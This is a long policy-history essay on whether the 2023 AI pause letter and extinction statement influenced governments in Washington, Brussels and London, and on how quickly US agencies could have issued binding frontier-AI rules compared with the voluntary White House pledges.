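The hurry could still be reasonable, because politicians often act on what voters may come to think, which the American political scientist V. O. Key called latent opinion. An official who remembered what happened with social media could expect parents who hardly thought about chatbots in 2023 to be furious in 2028 if something went wrong, and to ask what the government had known. Concern that is wide, shallow and shared by both parties is a good reason to prepare early. It also lets a government choose how early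 to act and by what means, because few voters will punish it for taking another three months.

Better data could still change this picture. No major pollster that spring asked people to choose between quick pledges from the companies and a binding law a year later, or asked what else Congress should postpone to make room for AI. But congressional offices and the White House log the letters, emails and calls they receive, and those logs would show whether people were asking, unprompted, for action before July. The administration's private polls on AI, if it had any, would also help. The public can begin requesting Biden's presidential records in January 2030.

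## Whether the letters moved governments

Few voters were pressing for AI measures by the summer of 2023, yet several governments had taken up the subject that spring. In September, six months after its pause letter, the Future of Life Institute wrote that the letter "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". It noted that the EU had since strengthened its draft AI law, Congress had held hearings and the White House had called emergency meetings. The institute's newsletter *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later* claimed more narrowly that the letter had started the conversation about existential risks, those that threaten humanity's survival. Stuart Russell compared governments to an office that had sent an automatic out-of-office reply to Alan Turing's 1951 warning about machines, then came back and read its email after the pause letter.

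The rival account is that ChatGPT had already alarmed governments, and that the pause letter and the extinction statement drew attention because of that alarm. The order of events helps to decide between the two accounts. If the pause letter started the discussion, officials should have been doing little about AI before the end of March.

### Policy windows and focusing events

In 1984 the American political scientist John Kingdon described three separate streams in government: problems competing for officials' attention, policies that specialists have worked out and want adopted, and politics, which includes who holds office, what interest groups want, and what politicians take the national mood to be. When the streams join, a policy window opens, and advocates have a short time to push their idea through. According to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), Kingdon built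 on earlier work in which problems and solutions exist independently and combine unpredictably. A solution may therefore be older than the problem it is attached to. For 2023, this theory predicts that governments would turn to ideas they already had, such as the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in Washington or the draft AI law in Brussels. Campaigners with a new demand, such as a pause, might help open the window but see governments adopt other people's ideas.

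Kingdon also coined the term "focusing event" for the push that gets a problem noticed, and he used it loosely to cover a disaster, a symbol that catches on, or a policymaker's own experience. By that definition, both the pause letter and Biden's session with ChatGPT in the Oval Office qualify. Thomas Birkland, another American political scientist, later narrowed the definition. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, sets out his version. A potential focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, and it does harm, or reveals possible harm, to a particular place or group. Officials and the public also learn of it at virtually the same time. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 fits this definition, and it broke a long deadlock in Congress over oil pollution. School shootings also draw attention but seldom change the law, because each side floods the debate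 with its own account of the problem.

Neither ChatGPT nor the letters fit Birkland's definition well. ChatGPT's launch was not a disaster, and months later many American adults still hadn't heard of it. The letters reached officials and the public at the same time, but they were warnings, and no disaster had occurred. Under his theory, we would expect plenty of attention but no law that broke a deadlock, which is roughly what happened in Washington.

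DeLeo and colleagues add two points that suit AI better. Signs of a problem can build up so quickly that they act like a sudden event, as cases did in the 2009 swine flu pandemic. A single event also seldom opens a policy window, which more often takes accumulated experience. *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, 2025) treats ChatGPT's launch and the rapid spread of similar products as the focusing event. If accumulated experience opened the window, the pause letter could have been one of several contributors, provided it came early enough to matter.

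### What had happened before the pause letter

The institute dated its letter 22 March, but the letter became news only around 29 March. Anything officials did before then can't have been a response to it.

In February 2023, weeks before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI's leaders showed it to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, according to Henshall (2024), in *How U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo is navigating America's AI future*, a profile for TIME. She had the model write a speech and found the result "alarmingly close" to her own. The profile appeared more than a year later, and the story is flattering, since she also said that she made a point of keeping up with AI and that "none of it was shocking". It also doesn't show that she did anything as a result. But by this account, a cabinet member had seen the most capable model of the day well before the institute asked anyone to stop building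 bigger ones. Her department includes NIST, which was already working on AI risk, and she later attended the 4 May meeting. Henshall thought ChatGPT's popularity had drawn Washington's attention to AI.

Jeff Zients became chief of staff in the same month. Several people familiar with the White House's work told Diamond that Zients, who knew the technology business well, deserved credit for the faster pace. His role makes it harder to credit either ChatGPT or the letter. A chief of staff with less interest in technology might have left AI to the science office, however many people were using the chatbot. In Kingdon's terms, the politics changed at the same time as the problem, so the dates alone can't separate their effects.

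OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public on 14 March. The next day Fortune published Kahn (2023), *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'*, so the company was also helping to attract attention. The institute's letter then set GPT-4 as the limit that developers should not exceed. Without that release, the institute would have had to write a different letter, so some of the credit for whatever the letter achieved belongs to GPT-4, which provoked it.

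Congress had also begun holding hearings on AI. In Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development*, published within days of the letter becoming news, Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, spoke of a recent hearing on the pros and cons of AI and of his plans for a series of them. The institute could reasonably say that later hearings dealt more with large-scale risks, but the hearings had started without it.

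The sense of alarm was new, though. Schiff's *Looking through a policy window* examined 63 federal documents on AI strategy from 2016 to 2020 and found minimal attention to focusing events. The federal government wrote a great deal about AI in those years without any particular shock to prompt it, so the change in tone by early 2023 needs an explanation. The only public shock by then was ChatGPT and the products that followed it.

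### From the pause letter to the 4 May meeting

The White House first responded to the pause letter on 30 March, at a press briefing mostly about other things. Peter Doocy of Fox News asked whether the government would regulate AI, as the signatories wanted. Karine Jean-Pierre, the press secretary, said that the Blueprint already addressed a number of the challenges in the letter, and that a "comprehensive process" was under way to give the government a cohesive approach to AI. She had nothing to announce. Doocy then quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thought a six-month pause was far too short and wanted an indefinite worldwide halt, because he expected that otherwise "literally everyone on Earth will die". Doocy asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. Jean-Pierre remarked on his delivery and again referred to the comprehensive process,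 which she mentioned at least five times during the briefing, according to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023).

There is some support for Jean-Pierre's answer, although press secretaries usually mention a process when they have nothing to announce, and Fox News described the White House as "largely on the sidelines". *PCAST Briefs Biden on AI Risks and Opportunities* (Ambrose, 2023) reported that on the same day Arati Prabhakar told an international summit on democracy that the administration was launching a resource centre for trustworthy AI, which would build on NIST's risk framework. She also wanted a national store of data and computing power for researchers. Such plans take more than a day to prepare, so some of the work Jean-Pierre described must have existed before the letter. But it was hardly an emergency programme, and most of it concerned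 research and guidance.

Biden spoke about AI to his science advisers on 4 April, less than a week later. He named risks to society, the economy and national security, then raised privacy, bias and disinformation. He said that technology companies had a responsibility to make sure their products were safe "before making them public". As the event ended, a reporter asked whether AI was dangerous. "It remains to be seen," Biden said. "It could be." The full text in Biden (2023), *Remarks in a Meeting With the President's Council of Advisers*, does not mention the pause letter, extinction or people losing control of AI.

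The previous week's news may well have helped prompt the reporter's question. Biden's remarks drew more on the Blueprint and his State of the Union address, both of which he cited. He could have been responding to the letter without naming it, but he would then probably have addressed the institute's main request, that companies stop training AI systems, and he talked about releasing products instead.

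The Associated Press story on the meeting, which Fortune carried, attributed AI's sudden prominence to ChatGPT. In it, Russell Wald of Stanford University did not expect the speech to change the government's hands-off approach much, but he thought Biden was "elevating attention to AI, which is desperately needed". The story also noted that Italy had temporarily blocked ChatGPT the week before. That went further than anything Washington did that spring, but Italy acted over data privacy at one company, which had little to do with the letter.

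Diamond placed the Oval Office demonstration in early April and wrote that AI's importance had by then been clear inside the West Wing for weeks. If he was right about both dates, the decision to make AI a priority came before the letter or at about the same time. But "weeks" is imprecise, and insiders were speaking in June about what they remembered from March.

Twelve members of the European Parliament (2023) gave the letter its most direct answer in an open letter of their own, *A call to action on very powerful AI*, published on 17 April (Agence Europe, *AI Act, European Parliament co-rapporteurs call for a high-level global summit*). They came from parties of the left, centre and right, and included the two members steering the AI Act, the EU's draft AI law, through the Parliament. They wrote that they shared some of the concerns in the institute's letter but disagreed with "some of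 its more alarmist statements". They agreed with what they called its core message, the need for "significant political attention".

This reading was generous, because the institute's core demand had been a pause, which the twelve did not support. They promised instead to add rules to the AI Act for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many uses. They also made a request that was not in the pause letter, asking Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, to convene a global summit that would agree on principles for controlling very powerful AI. EU and US officials were to settle a preliminary agenda at the next meeting of their joint forum, the Trade and Technology Council.

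The members gave the public's new access to powerful AI and the rapid improvement of the models as their first reasons for reconsidering their work, and mentioned the letter after that. The two members steering the AI Act had already proposed stricter treatment of text generators earlier in the year. The letter therefore can't have given the Parliament the idea of regulating such systems, but it probably made the twelve more confident in their position, and it gave them an occasion to speak publicly as a group.

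The White House meeting with the four chief executives followed on 4 May. The institute presumably had this meeting in mind when it wrote of emergency meetings, and the pause letter could have contributed to it because the letter came first. The extinction statement can't have contributed, because the Center for AI Safety published it 26 days after the meeting. The two documents are easy to confuse in hindsight, especially since senior people from all four companies at the meeting signed the statement. These companies had already spoken with the government by then, so the statement may partly reflect what they were already telling officials in private.

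### What leaders did with the extinction statement

The British government also took up AI risk before the statement appeared. On 24 May, six days earlier, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", and the voluntary steps the companies were considering, according to the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). The government had thus mentioned existential risk in an official document before the Center for AI Safety called for making it a priority. All three executives later signed the Center's statement. The leaders of the G7, a group of large democracies, had also discussed AI and recently set up a working group on it.

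On 30 May a reporter asked Jean-Pierre whether Biden agreed that AI posed a risk of extinction on a par with nuclear war and pandemics. She avoided answering, saying instead that AI was one of the most powerful technologies of the time and that the country had to mitigate its risks to seize its opportunities (Rev transcript, 2023). She then brought up the meeting with the chief executives and their duty to ensure that products were safe before release. She attributed the new document to "Elon Musk and CEOs", but Musk had signed the March letter, not this one, so she had probably not studied it closely.

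In March she could answer only with a document from the previous October and a process, but by the end of May she could cite a meeting with the president and vice president. Public warnings prompt questions from reporters, and a White House that expects those questions has a reason to arrange an answer. The letters may plausibly have hurried officials in this way, but nobody has produced evidence that an official planned the meeting for this purpose.

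Sunak was more forthcoming and shared the statement on Twitter on 31 May, as ITV News' *Should Artificial Intelligence be regulated after warnings humanity could face 'extinction'?* (2023) reported. Speaking to journalists, he began with AI's benefits, such as new antibiotics and help for paralysed people to walk. He accepted that reports of existential risk would concern people and wanted them "to be reassured that the government is looking very carefully at this", according to BBC News' *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn*. As evidence, he cited his earlier meeting with the executives and his talks at the G7.

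At London Tech Week in June, Sunak was asked whether he believed AI posed an existential risk. According to The Independent's *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation*, he talked first about jobs and misuse, then about models that could do things their makers had not foreseen. He said this led to talk of significant risks "that some would call existential". He found that concerning, but attributed the word to others. By 26 October he had stopped doing so. LBC's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority* (2023) reports that, in a speech at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, he repeated the statement almost word for word, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He still opened the speech by calling himself "unashamedly optimistic" about technology (Sunak, 2023, *Prime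 Minister's speech on AI*).

Von der Leyen had quoted the whole sentence to the European Parliament on 13 September, in von der Leyen (2023), *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*. She spoke of a "narrowing window of opportunity" to guide the technology, and the Future of Life Institute presented this in its newsletter as a sign of growing urgency among lawmakers. But her proposals were mostly familiar. She wanted the Parliament and the member states to adopt the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in 2021, and promised to work with companies to get them to follow its principles voluntarily before it took effect. She cited the seven companies' pledges in the United States as an example of this approach. She also offered start-ups time on Europe's supercomputers to help them train models. Her newest idea on risk was a global panel of scientists, companies and independent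 experts, modelled on the one that advises governments about climate change.

This is close to what Kingdon's theory predicts. A new and frightening sentence was used to introduce a law that was more than two years old and a stopgap that Washington had already tried.

### What insiders and scholars credited

The people who worked on US policy mostly credited ChatGPT. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, the former White House official, told Diamond that ChatGPT had served to "democratize the fear", and he thought that Congress and the White House both then "went into high gear". The member of the National AI Advisory Committee who spoke of a wake-up call also traced it to ChatGPT. Diamond mentioned the executives' warning of extinction, but as part of the attention that ChatGPT had attracted.

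This testimony has weaknesses. Venkatasubramanian left the White House in the summer of 2022, so he was judging his former colleagues from outside. Serving officials had a reason to credit the technology rather than a campaign, since responding to what it could do looks better than being embarrassed into acting by a pressure group. People in 2023 also used "ChatGPT" as shorthand for everything happening in AI, possibly including the letters. Even so, outside advisers and serving officials both credited ChatGPT.

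Nearly everyone who vouched for the letter's influence had written or signed it. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of both Skype and the institute, said he had wanted to see how people responded and found the results "mindblowing". BBC News, a more independent source, reported in May that coverage of the "existential" threat had snowballed since the March letter. This supports the newsletter's narrow claim about existential risk, but does little to support the broad claim about AI risk in general.

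Academic work on Britain gives mixed evidence. Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, found that the UK changed its approach to AI in response to a perceived crisis and talk of a threat to humanity, but traced those fears to the public release of generative models in late 2022 and early 2023. The lawyer Sanchez-Graells thought that claims of an existential threat seemed to have "jolted" Sunak into action. Both can be right if the products caused the alarm and the warnings focused it on a threat to humanity.

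### Agenda, subject and action

Much of the argument about the letters comes from treating three possible effects as one. The letters may have put AI on governments' agenda, changed which risks politicians discussed once it was there, or changed what governments did.

The institute's claim about the agenda is mostly wrong. Before the letter became news, the EU had been working on an AI law for two years, Raimondo had seen GPT-4, a Senate committee had held a hearing and White House staff had work under way. ChatGPT probably did much more to put AI on the agenda, with help from GPT-4 and Zients. The letter may have brought some meetings forward by days or weeks, but the chief executives would probably have gone to the White House by the end of the summer without it.

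The strongest evidence that the letters influenced governments is the change in which risks leaders discussed. In early April, Biden's list covered privacy, bias and disinformation, and mentioned national security only briefly. Within two months a British prime minister was discussing existential threats with chief executives, and by the autumn he and the head of the European Commission were both repeating the extinction statement. Hinton's interviews about the dangers after he left Google, and the worries executives raised in person, may also have contributed that spring. The effect was smaller in Washington. The press secretary would not use the word "extinction", and *To shape the future of AI, we must act quickly*, by Raimondo and Secretary of State Antony Blinken, opened its case for speed with the printing press and GPT-4 rather than the letters.

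There is least evidence that the letters changed what governments did. None of the governments discussed here ordered a pause. The July pledges addressed some of the signatories' concerns, such as models that could help make biological weapons, but the companies negotiating the text shared those concerns, so officials did not need a public letter to learn of them. The European rules for foundation models are the most likely exception, because the members of the European Parliament who promised them mentioned the pause letter when doing so. Those members also asked Biden and von der Leyen to convene an AI summit. Britain held one in November, but it is a weaker exception because neither leader had convened it and Sunak had his own reasons for wanting Britain in the lead.

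### Records that would settle it

The most useful document would be the first email proposing the 4 May meeting. If somebody in Zients's office sent it before 29 March, the institute can't claim credit for the meeting. An email from the first days of April that mentions the letter would give the institute a better case than most insiders have allowed. Drafts of Biden's remarks to his science advisers would also help, as would the date his staff put AI on that day's programme.

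Some of the evidence is easier to get than Biden's own papers. The Freedom of Information Act covers the Commerce Department, so anyone can request Raimondo's calendar for February 2023 and any record of what she told her staff after seeing GPT-4. EU citizens and residents have a right to request the Parliament's successive drafts of the rules on foundation models, which would show whether negotiators rewrote the rules after the letter or had already written most of them. In Britain, civil servants' notes for Sunak's meeting on 24 May might show whether the government or the companies wanted existential threats on the list.

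Researchers could also measure attention without any new documents. To study Covid-19, DeLeo and colleagues counted how often the New York Times and the Congressional Record, which prints what members say on the floor, mentioned various diseases each quarter. A weekly count of mentions of AI from November 2022, with a separate count for words like "extinction", would show whether each jumped after ChatGPT, GPT-4 or the letters. The counts would be a fair test of who started the public conversation, but researchers could learn little from them about private decisions in the White House.

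## Whether binding US rules could have come as quickly

The White House announced the pledges 78 days after the meeting with the chief executives. Judging by how long earlier rules took, no American agency could have written a binding safety rule for frontier models in that time. Even a faster procedure would not have allowed agencies to impose several of the duties in the pledges, because Congress had not given any agency the power to do so. The government did already have the power to make companies report to it, and could use that power without writing a rule.

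### The steps from a statute to a binding rule

An agency first has to find a statute that gives it power over the subject. This is quick if Congress has given a clear instruction. Otherwise, its lawyers must argue that an older law covers the new problem, and if a court later disagrees, the agency has wasted the rest of its work.

Staff then gather evidence and write a draft. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the general law on how agencies make rules, sets no time limit for this stage, but other laws add work. Agencies must consider the effect on small businesses under the Regulatory Flexibility Act, and get the White House budget office's approval for most new demands for information under the Paperwork Reduction Act. Presidents have added their own requirements, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Rulemaking Process* ranks those in Executive Order 12866, signed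 by President Bill Clinton in 1993, as the most important. The order requires agencies to estimate the costs and benefits of significant rules and send the drafts to the White House for review.

The White House generally has 90 days for this review. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, examined 12 rules that had gone through it and found that ten had changed as a result (*Federal Rulemaking*, 2009). In one case, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required makers of dietary supplements to keep reserve samples for two years instead of three. In 2023 independent agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) did not have to send their rules to the White House.

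Next the agency publishes its proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and invites comments. The Administrative Procedure Act sets no minimum comment period, though Clinton's order recommends at least 60 days in most cases. The agency must then consider the comments and answer the significant ones, which can be a lot of work. When the FTC proposed changes to its telemarketing rules in 2002, it received 64,000 comments, held a public forum and published the final version 364 days after the proposal (Lubbers, 2015, *It's Time to Remove the "Mossified" Procedures for FTC Rulemaking*).

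A significant rule goes back to the White House before final publication. It usually takes effect at least 30 days after publication. The Congressional Review Act extends this minimum to 60 days for major rules, mostly those that affect the economy by $100 million or more a year.

Opponents can also sue, and a court can set a rule aside if the agency lacked the power to make it or didn't justify it properly. In 1979 a federal appeals court set aside an FTC rule on vocational schools before it took effect, although the agency had spent more than four years on it. But the law professor William Jordan found that agencies saved at least part of their policy for all but five of the 61 rules that the federal appeals court in Washington sent back between 1985 and 1995.

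### How long past rules took

For a 2009 report, GAO randomly chose 16 major or otherwise significant rules that four agencies had finished between January 2006 and May 2008. The agencies were the Transportation Department, the Environmental Protection Agency, the FDA and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. The rules took just over four years on average from start to final publication. The SEC's four rules averaged a little over one year, and the FDA's four averaged seven. Individual rules ranged from eight months, for an SEC rule on online forums for shareholders, to nearly 14 years, for an FDA rule on the drug information that doctors receive.

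Most of these rules took at least as long to prepare as they took to go from proposal to final publication. Preparation averaged about 2.6 years. GAO acknowledged that its sample did not represent all rules, and the starting dates were the agencies' best estimates. Still, the long preparation matters because most research on the speed of rulemaking measures only from the proposal onward.

Jacob Gersen and Anne Joseph O'Connell, law professors who advised the White House on rulemaking in 2009, also measured the time from proposal to final rule. They used the government's twice-yearly list of planned rules, which gave them a much larger sample than GAO's. Agencies took an average of 503 days to finish significant rules that were proposed between 1995 and 2008 and eventually completed. The Commerce Department was the quickest cabinet department, averaging 175 days across all its rules, not just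 significant ones. Significant rules with a deadline from Congress or a court came out only about three weeks sooner than other significant rules.

Lawyers have argued for decades about whether growing requirements have made agencies too slow to do their jobs, a problem they call ossification. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) describes earlier research that cast doubt on the idea, including a 1992 study of 150 environmental rules in which Neil Kerwin and Scott Furlong found barely any link between White House review and delay. Jason and Susan Yackee then compared rules the Interior Department proposed up to 1975 with those from 1976 to 1990, after courts and presidents had added many of the requirements.

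The department produced over 50% more rules a year in the later period and still finished almost nine in ten of its proposals, but it took longer. It turned about 80% of the earlier proposals into final rules within 200 days, compared with about 40% of the later ones. After a year, the shares were about 90% and 65%. In the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, the law professor Richard Pierce replied to the Yackees that delay was a serious problem by any sensible standard, since agencies rarely met the deadlines Congress set for them.

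For AI, this dispute matters less than the figures both sides rely on. Even in the quicker period, about a fifth of the Interior Department's proposals took more than 200 days to become rules, not counting the time spent drafting them. Nobody in the debate thinks 78 days from first idea to final rule was ever normal.

The FTC's experience is more relevant, because the FTC would have handled deceptive AI products. Since 1975 it has had to follow a special procedure for most rules against unfair or deceptive practices. Before proposing a rule, it must publish an advance notice and alert committees in Congress. It must hold a hearing if anyone asks for one, and participants can cross-examine each other's witnesses on disputed facts. Until 2021 the FTC's own rules also required a staff report and another round of public comments after the hearing.

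Lubbers found that the seven rules the FTC issued under this procedure took an average of 5.57 years. Congress has let the agency use ordinary notice and comment for particular subjects, such as children's online privacy. The FTC issued 12 rules that way between 1993 and 2009, and they took an average of 287 days from proposal, with a median of 190. The quickest, on labels for recycled oil, took 64 days.

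The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of the procedure. Congress had already decided that the FTC should regulate these 12 subjects, and in several cases had told it roughly how, so the agency had less to argue about. The FTC dropped some of its own extra steps in its *Revisions to Rules of Practice* (2021), and blamed "self-imposed red tape" for past delays in an accompanying statement (FTC). A later rule against impersonating businesses and government bodies took a little over two years from advance notice to final publication, which was much faster but still far too slow for the summer of 2023.

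### A rule begun on 4 May 2023

The table applies the fastest and average times from these studies to a hypothetical rule on frontier models. In this scenario, Congress had already given an agency clear power over the models, and the agency's staff started work on the day the chief executives came to the White House.

| Stage | At the fastest times | At the average times |
|---|---|---|
| Work begins | 4 May 2023 | 4 May 2023 |
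| Draft goes to the White House | 3 August 2023 | during 2025 |
| Agency publishes the proposal | 9 August 2023 | December 2025 |
| Agency publishes the final rule | 12 October 2023 | spring 2027 |
| Rule takes effect | 11 November 2023 | summer 2027 |

The fast timetable combines record times from different rules: three months of preparation for the SEC's shareholder rule, six days of White House review for the quickest case of 2007, and 64 days of comments and revision for the recycled oil rule. It then adds the usual 30 days before a rule takes effect. No single rule in these studies was this fast at every stage. Even on this timetable, the draft would not have been ready until two weeks after the companies made their pledges, and the rule would have taken effect almost four months after the pledges.

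If the agency had moved from proposal to final rule as quickly as in the recycled oil case, it would have needed to publish its proposal by 18 May to issue a final rule on 21 July. Staff would have had two weeks to decide which models to cover, what tests to require and what counted as passing, at a time when Arati Prabhakar thought nobody had the tools to judge whether a model was safe.

At average speed, the agency would still be working on the rule in December 2026. The median is a better guide to a typical rule, because a few very slow ones raise GAO's average. The median preparation time was about 1.7 years, which would put the proposal in January 2025, the month Biden left office. GAO found that at every change of party since 1981, the new administration had asked agencies to delay recent rules while it reconsidered them. A typical rule on frontier models would therefore have depended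 on the next president's support.

Zients was right that ordinary regulation could not be finished in weeks. But if a rule takes years, that is also a reason to start it immediately and use pledges in the meantime. The White House could have announced both on the same day. No agency announced in May 2023 that it was starting a safety rule for frontier models, most likely because none had clear authority to write one.

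### The Commerce Department's reporting rule

The closest thing to a real test of how quickly binding rules could have come was a reporting requirement for AI developers. In October 2023, Biden ordered the Commerce Department to require developers of the most powerful models to report to the government. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule for this on 11 September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024).

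Anyone in the United States who trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations, or acquired a sufficiently powerful computing cluster, would have had to notify the Bureau of Industry and Security every quarter and include their plans for the next six months. The bureau would then have given them 30 days to answer questions about how they protected their training runs and model weights, who owned the weights, and how the models had done in tests for dangers such as helping to make biological weapons. It wanted to know whether the models could withstand cyberattacks and how easily hostile groups might misuse them.

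Few rules would be easier for an agency to write. The bureau expected it to affect at most 15 companies, all of them rich, and to take them about 5,000 hours of work a year in total, or about 330 hours each if all 15 had to report. The president's order had already defined the models and set the thresholds. The rule did not require companies to pass any test, so the bureau did not have to decide what a safe model was. At the time, almost no existing models, if any, had reached the threshold.

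Yet the bureau published its proposal 317 days after Biden's order and took comments for 30 days, until 11 October 2024. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) summarizes a copy from mid-November, when the rule was still only a proposal. The bureau had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. That was 131 days after the proposal, while the Commerce Department had previously averaged 175 days from proposal to final rule.

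If the bureau had started on 4 May 2023, taken the same 317 days to publish a proposal and then finished at the department's average speed, the final rule would have appeared in September 2024, nearly 14 months after the pledges, even though it would only have collected information.

Another Commerce Department rule suggests that such delays come partly from low priority. In January 2021 an executive order told the department to write rules requiring American cloud companies to check the identity of their foreign customers. The department published an advance notice and then took no further step for about two years, according to the law firm Covington. Biden's October 2023 order gave it 90 days to propose similar rules, which would also require the companies to report foreign customers who trained large AI models. The department had a proposal ready by late January 2024. Gersen and O'Connell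 found that deadlines make little difference on average, but in this case the president's attention evidently got the department to resume work it had neglected.

### Reports without a rule

The bureau was already collecting the information its reporting rule would require, so it had good reason not to rush the rule. On 26 January 2024, 88 days after Biden's order, it sent a compulsory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning the most powerful models. Three days later the White House announced that agencies had completed every task due within 90 days, and that developers now had to share their safety test results with the government. Axios pointed out that little was known about the substance of the agencies' work.

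The survey relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president obtain information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. The words "or otherwise" meant that the bureau could send out questions without first publishing a proposal or taking public comments. A company that wilfully refuses to answer commits a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison.

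All of this could have happened in May 2023. President Barack Obama had delegated the power to the Commerce Department in 2012. The bureau regularly used it to survey industries for the armed forces, NASA and other agencies, and the budget office had given standing approval for such surveys. The bureau would not have needed that approval to question only the companies that later made the pledges, because the Paperwork Reduction Act generally applies only when an agency puts identical questions to ten or more people or companies.

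Counting the same 88 days from 4 May gives 31 July, ten days after the pledges. This may be too optimistic, since White House staff had spent months preparing the October order, partly to decide which models to cover. But the bureau could have started with a simpler survey, asking the four companies that attended the meeting what they were training, how they had tested it and how they protected it, and left the definitions for later. The bureau could probably have issued a binding demand for information by 21 July if somebody had decided on it early in May.

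Officials had reasons to hesitate. The best-known uses of the Defense Production Act concern supplies, such as getting the government's orders for military equipment filled first, and asking for a chatbot's test results was a new use. Covington noted that Biden's order did not identify which section of the law it relied on. The bureau explained in 2024 that makers of aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software were using AI, so the government had to know how reliable the models were and whether enemies could sabotage or exploit them. This is a sensible argument about the most capable models, but it would have been harder to make in May 2023, when the best-known product was a chatbot used for tasks such as writing song lyrics.

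At a hearing in December 2023, Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, complained that Biden had invoked "extraordinary emergency powers" (House Committee on Oversight and Accountability, *White House Policy on AI*, 2024). Section 705 does not depend on a declared emergency, but her objection shows that using the law could draw political opposition. It could also have led to a lawsuit. Officials may also have thought that a legal demand would spoil the negotiations, since they wanted the companies to offer more than information.

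The government must keep answers obtained under section 705 secret unless the president decides that secrecy would harm the national defence, so the power could not have replaced the public reports that the companies promised in July. The bureau also could not use it to make a company fix a dangerous model or hold back its release. It could demand the results of safety tests, but a company that had barely tested its model would have had little to report.

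### Skipping the comments

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency can skip notice and comment when it has "good cause", meaning that the procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or against the public interest. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2012) describes such exceptions as a way to speed up rulemaking. Agencies sometimes use the exception for routine cleanup, as the FTC did in 2012 when it withdrew rules on subjects that Congress had transferred to another agency.

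Agencies can also save time by publishing a proposal and a final rule together when they expect no objections. One of the FDA rules in GAO's sample, on substances that damage the ozone layer, came out this way but still took 11 months because the agency had to prepare it first. Even without waiting for comments, an agency would therefore have had to draft a rule exceptionally quickly to match the speed of the pledges.

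Export controls are a similar case. Congress has exempted them from notice and comment, yet the chip controls that Ben Buchanan worked on took from 2021 until October 2022. Most of that time must have gone into working out what the government wanted and getting agreement on it. An AI safety rule would have raised similar questions.

To claim good cause in 2023, an agency would also have had to explain why the public could not wait for an ordinary rule, and courts read the good cause exception narrowly. The White House's own uncertainty about the models' safety would have made this difficult, because uncertainty may be a good reason for caution but is weak evidence of an emergency.

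The Biden administration had already shown how fast an agency could issue a binding rule when it claimed an emergency. On 9 September 2021 the president announced that large employers would have to make their workers get vaccinated against Covid-19 or take weekly tests. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates safety at work, published the binding rule on 5 November. This took 57 days, three weeks less than the pledges took. The agency had a special power to issue emergency standards without first taking public comments, and it could point to a pandemic that had killed hundreds of thousands of Americans.

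On 13 January 2022 the Supreme Court blocked the rule because it thought the agency probably lacked the authority to impose it. The rule is the best counterexample to the claim that binding rules always take too long, but it also shows that a rule issued quickly can be blocked for lack of authority. An AI rule would have had a weaker legal basis, because no agency had a comparable emergency power over frontier models.

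### What consumer law could do

The FTC could act against AI companies under its existing powers, and it opened an investigation of OpenAI in the same month as the pledges. Using existing law was therefore as quick as negotiating promises, and it had legal force.

An FTC investigation, though, usually follows a complaint or some sign of harm, while the companies promised to look for dangers before they released a model. In its 2021 statement, the FTC said it wanted more rules because without them a business could keep harming customers until the agency caught it and took it to court for the first time. The agency had also lost an important power to recover money for victims, and it regarded rules as only a partial substitute.

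The FTC might have tried to treat the release of an untested model as an unfair practice. But by statute, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and the benefits do not outweigh it. The FTC could probably meet this standard for a product that leaked people's private data. For a model that might one day help someone build a weapon, it would have had to prove that the injury was likely and weigh it against the benefits to everyone else who used the model. A general rule on testing would also have had to go through the FTC's special rulemaking procedure, which had rarely taken less than two years.

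### Where time was short and where authority was missing

Lack of time is a weak justification for not requiring reports to the government. The authority existed, though using it carried some legal risk, and the bureau could probably have sent a first survey within days of the July announcement or even before it. In May, it still lacked an instruction to send one and a list of questions.

Time and effort also explain the delay in guidance on the government's own use of AI. The budget office published a draft two days after the October order, but Mace told the December hearing that an existing law had required the guidance more than two years earlier. The administration already had the authority to write it, and plenty of time.

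The FTC had the authority to write rules against deception, and it could have argued that some unlabelled AI-generated images and voices deceive consumers. But a labelling rule would have taken years under the agency's special procedure, so the officials' complaint about slow regulation is fair for deceptive content. Requiring every image generator to add a watermark would also have covered many pictures that mislead nobody, and the FTC would probably have needed help from Congress to impose that requirement.

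The bureau came closer to lacking authority over the protection of model weights. It could use the Defense Production Act to ask companies about their security. It could also restrict the export of weights, as it did in a January 2025 rule that the Trump administration later decided to scrap. But neither power gave it general authority to order American companies to secure their weights at home.

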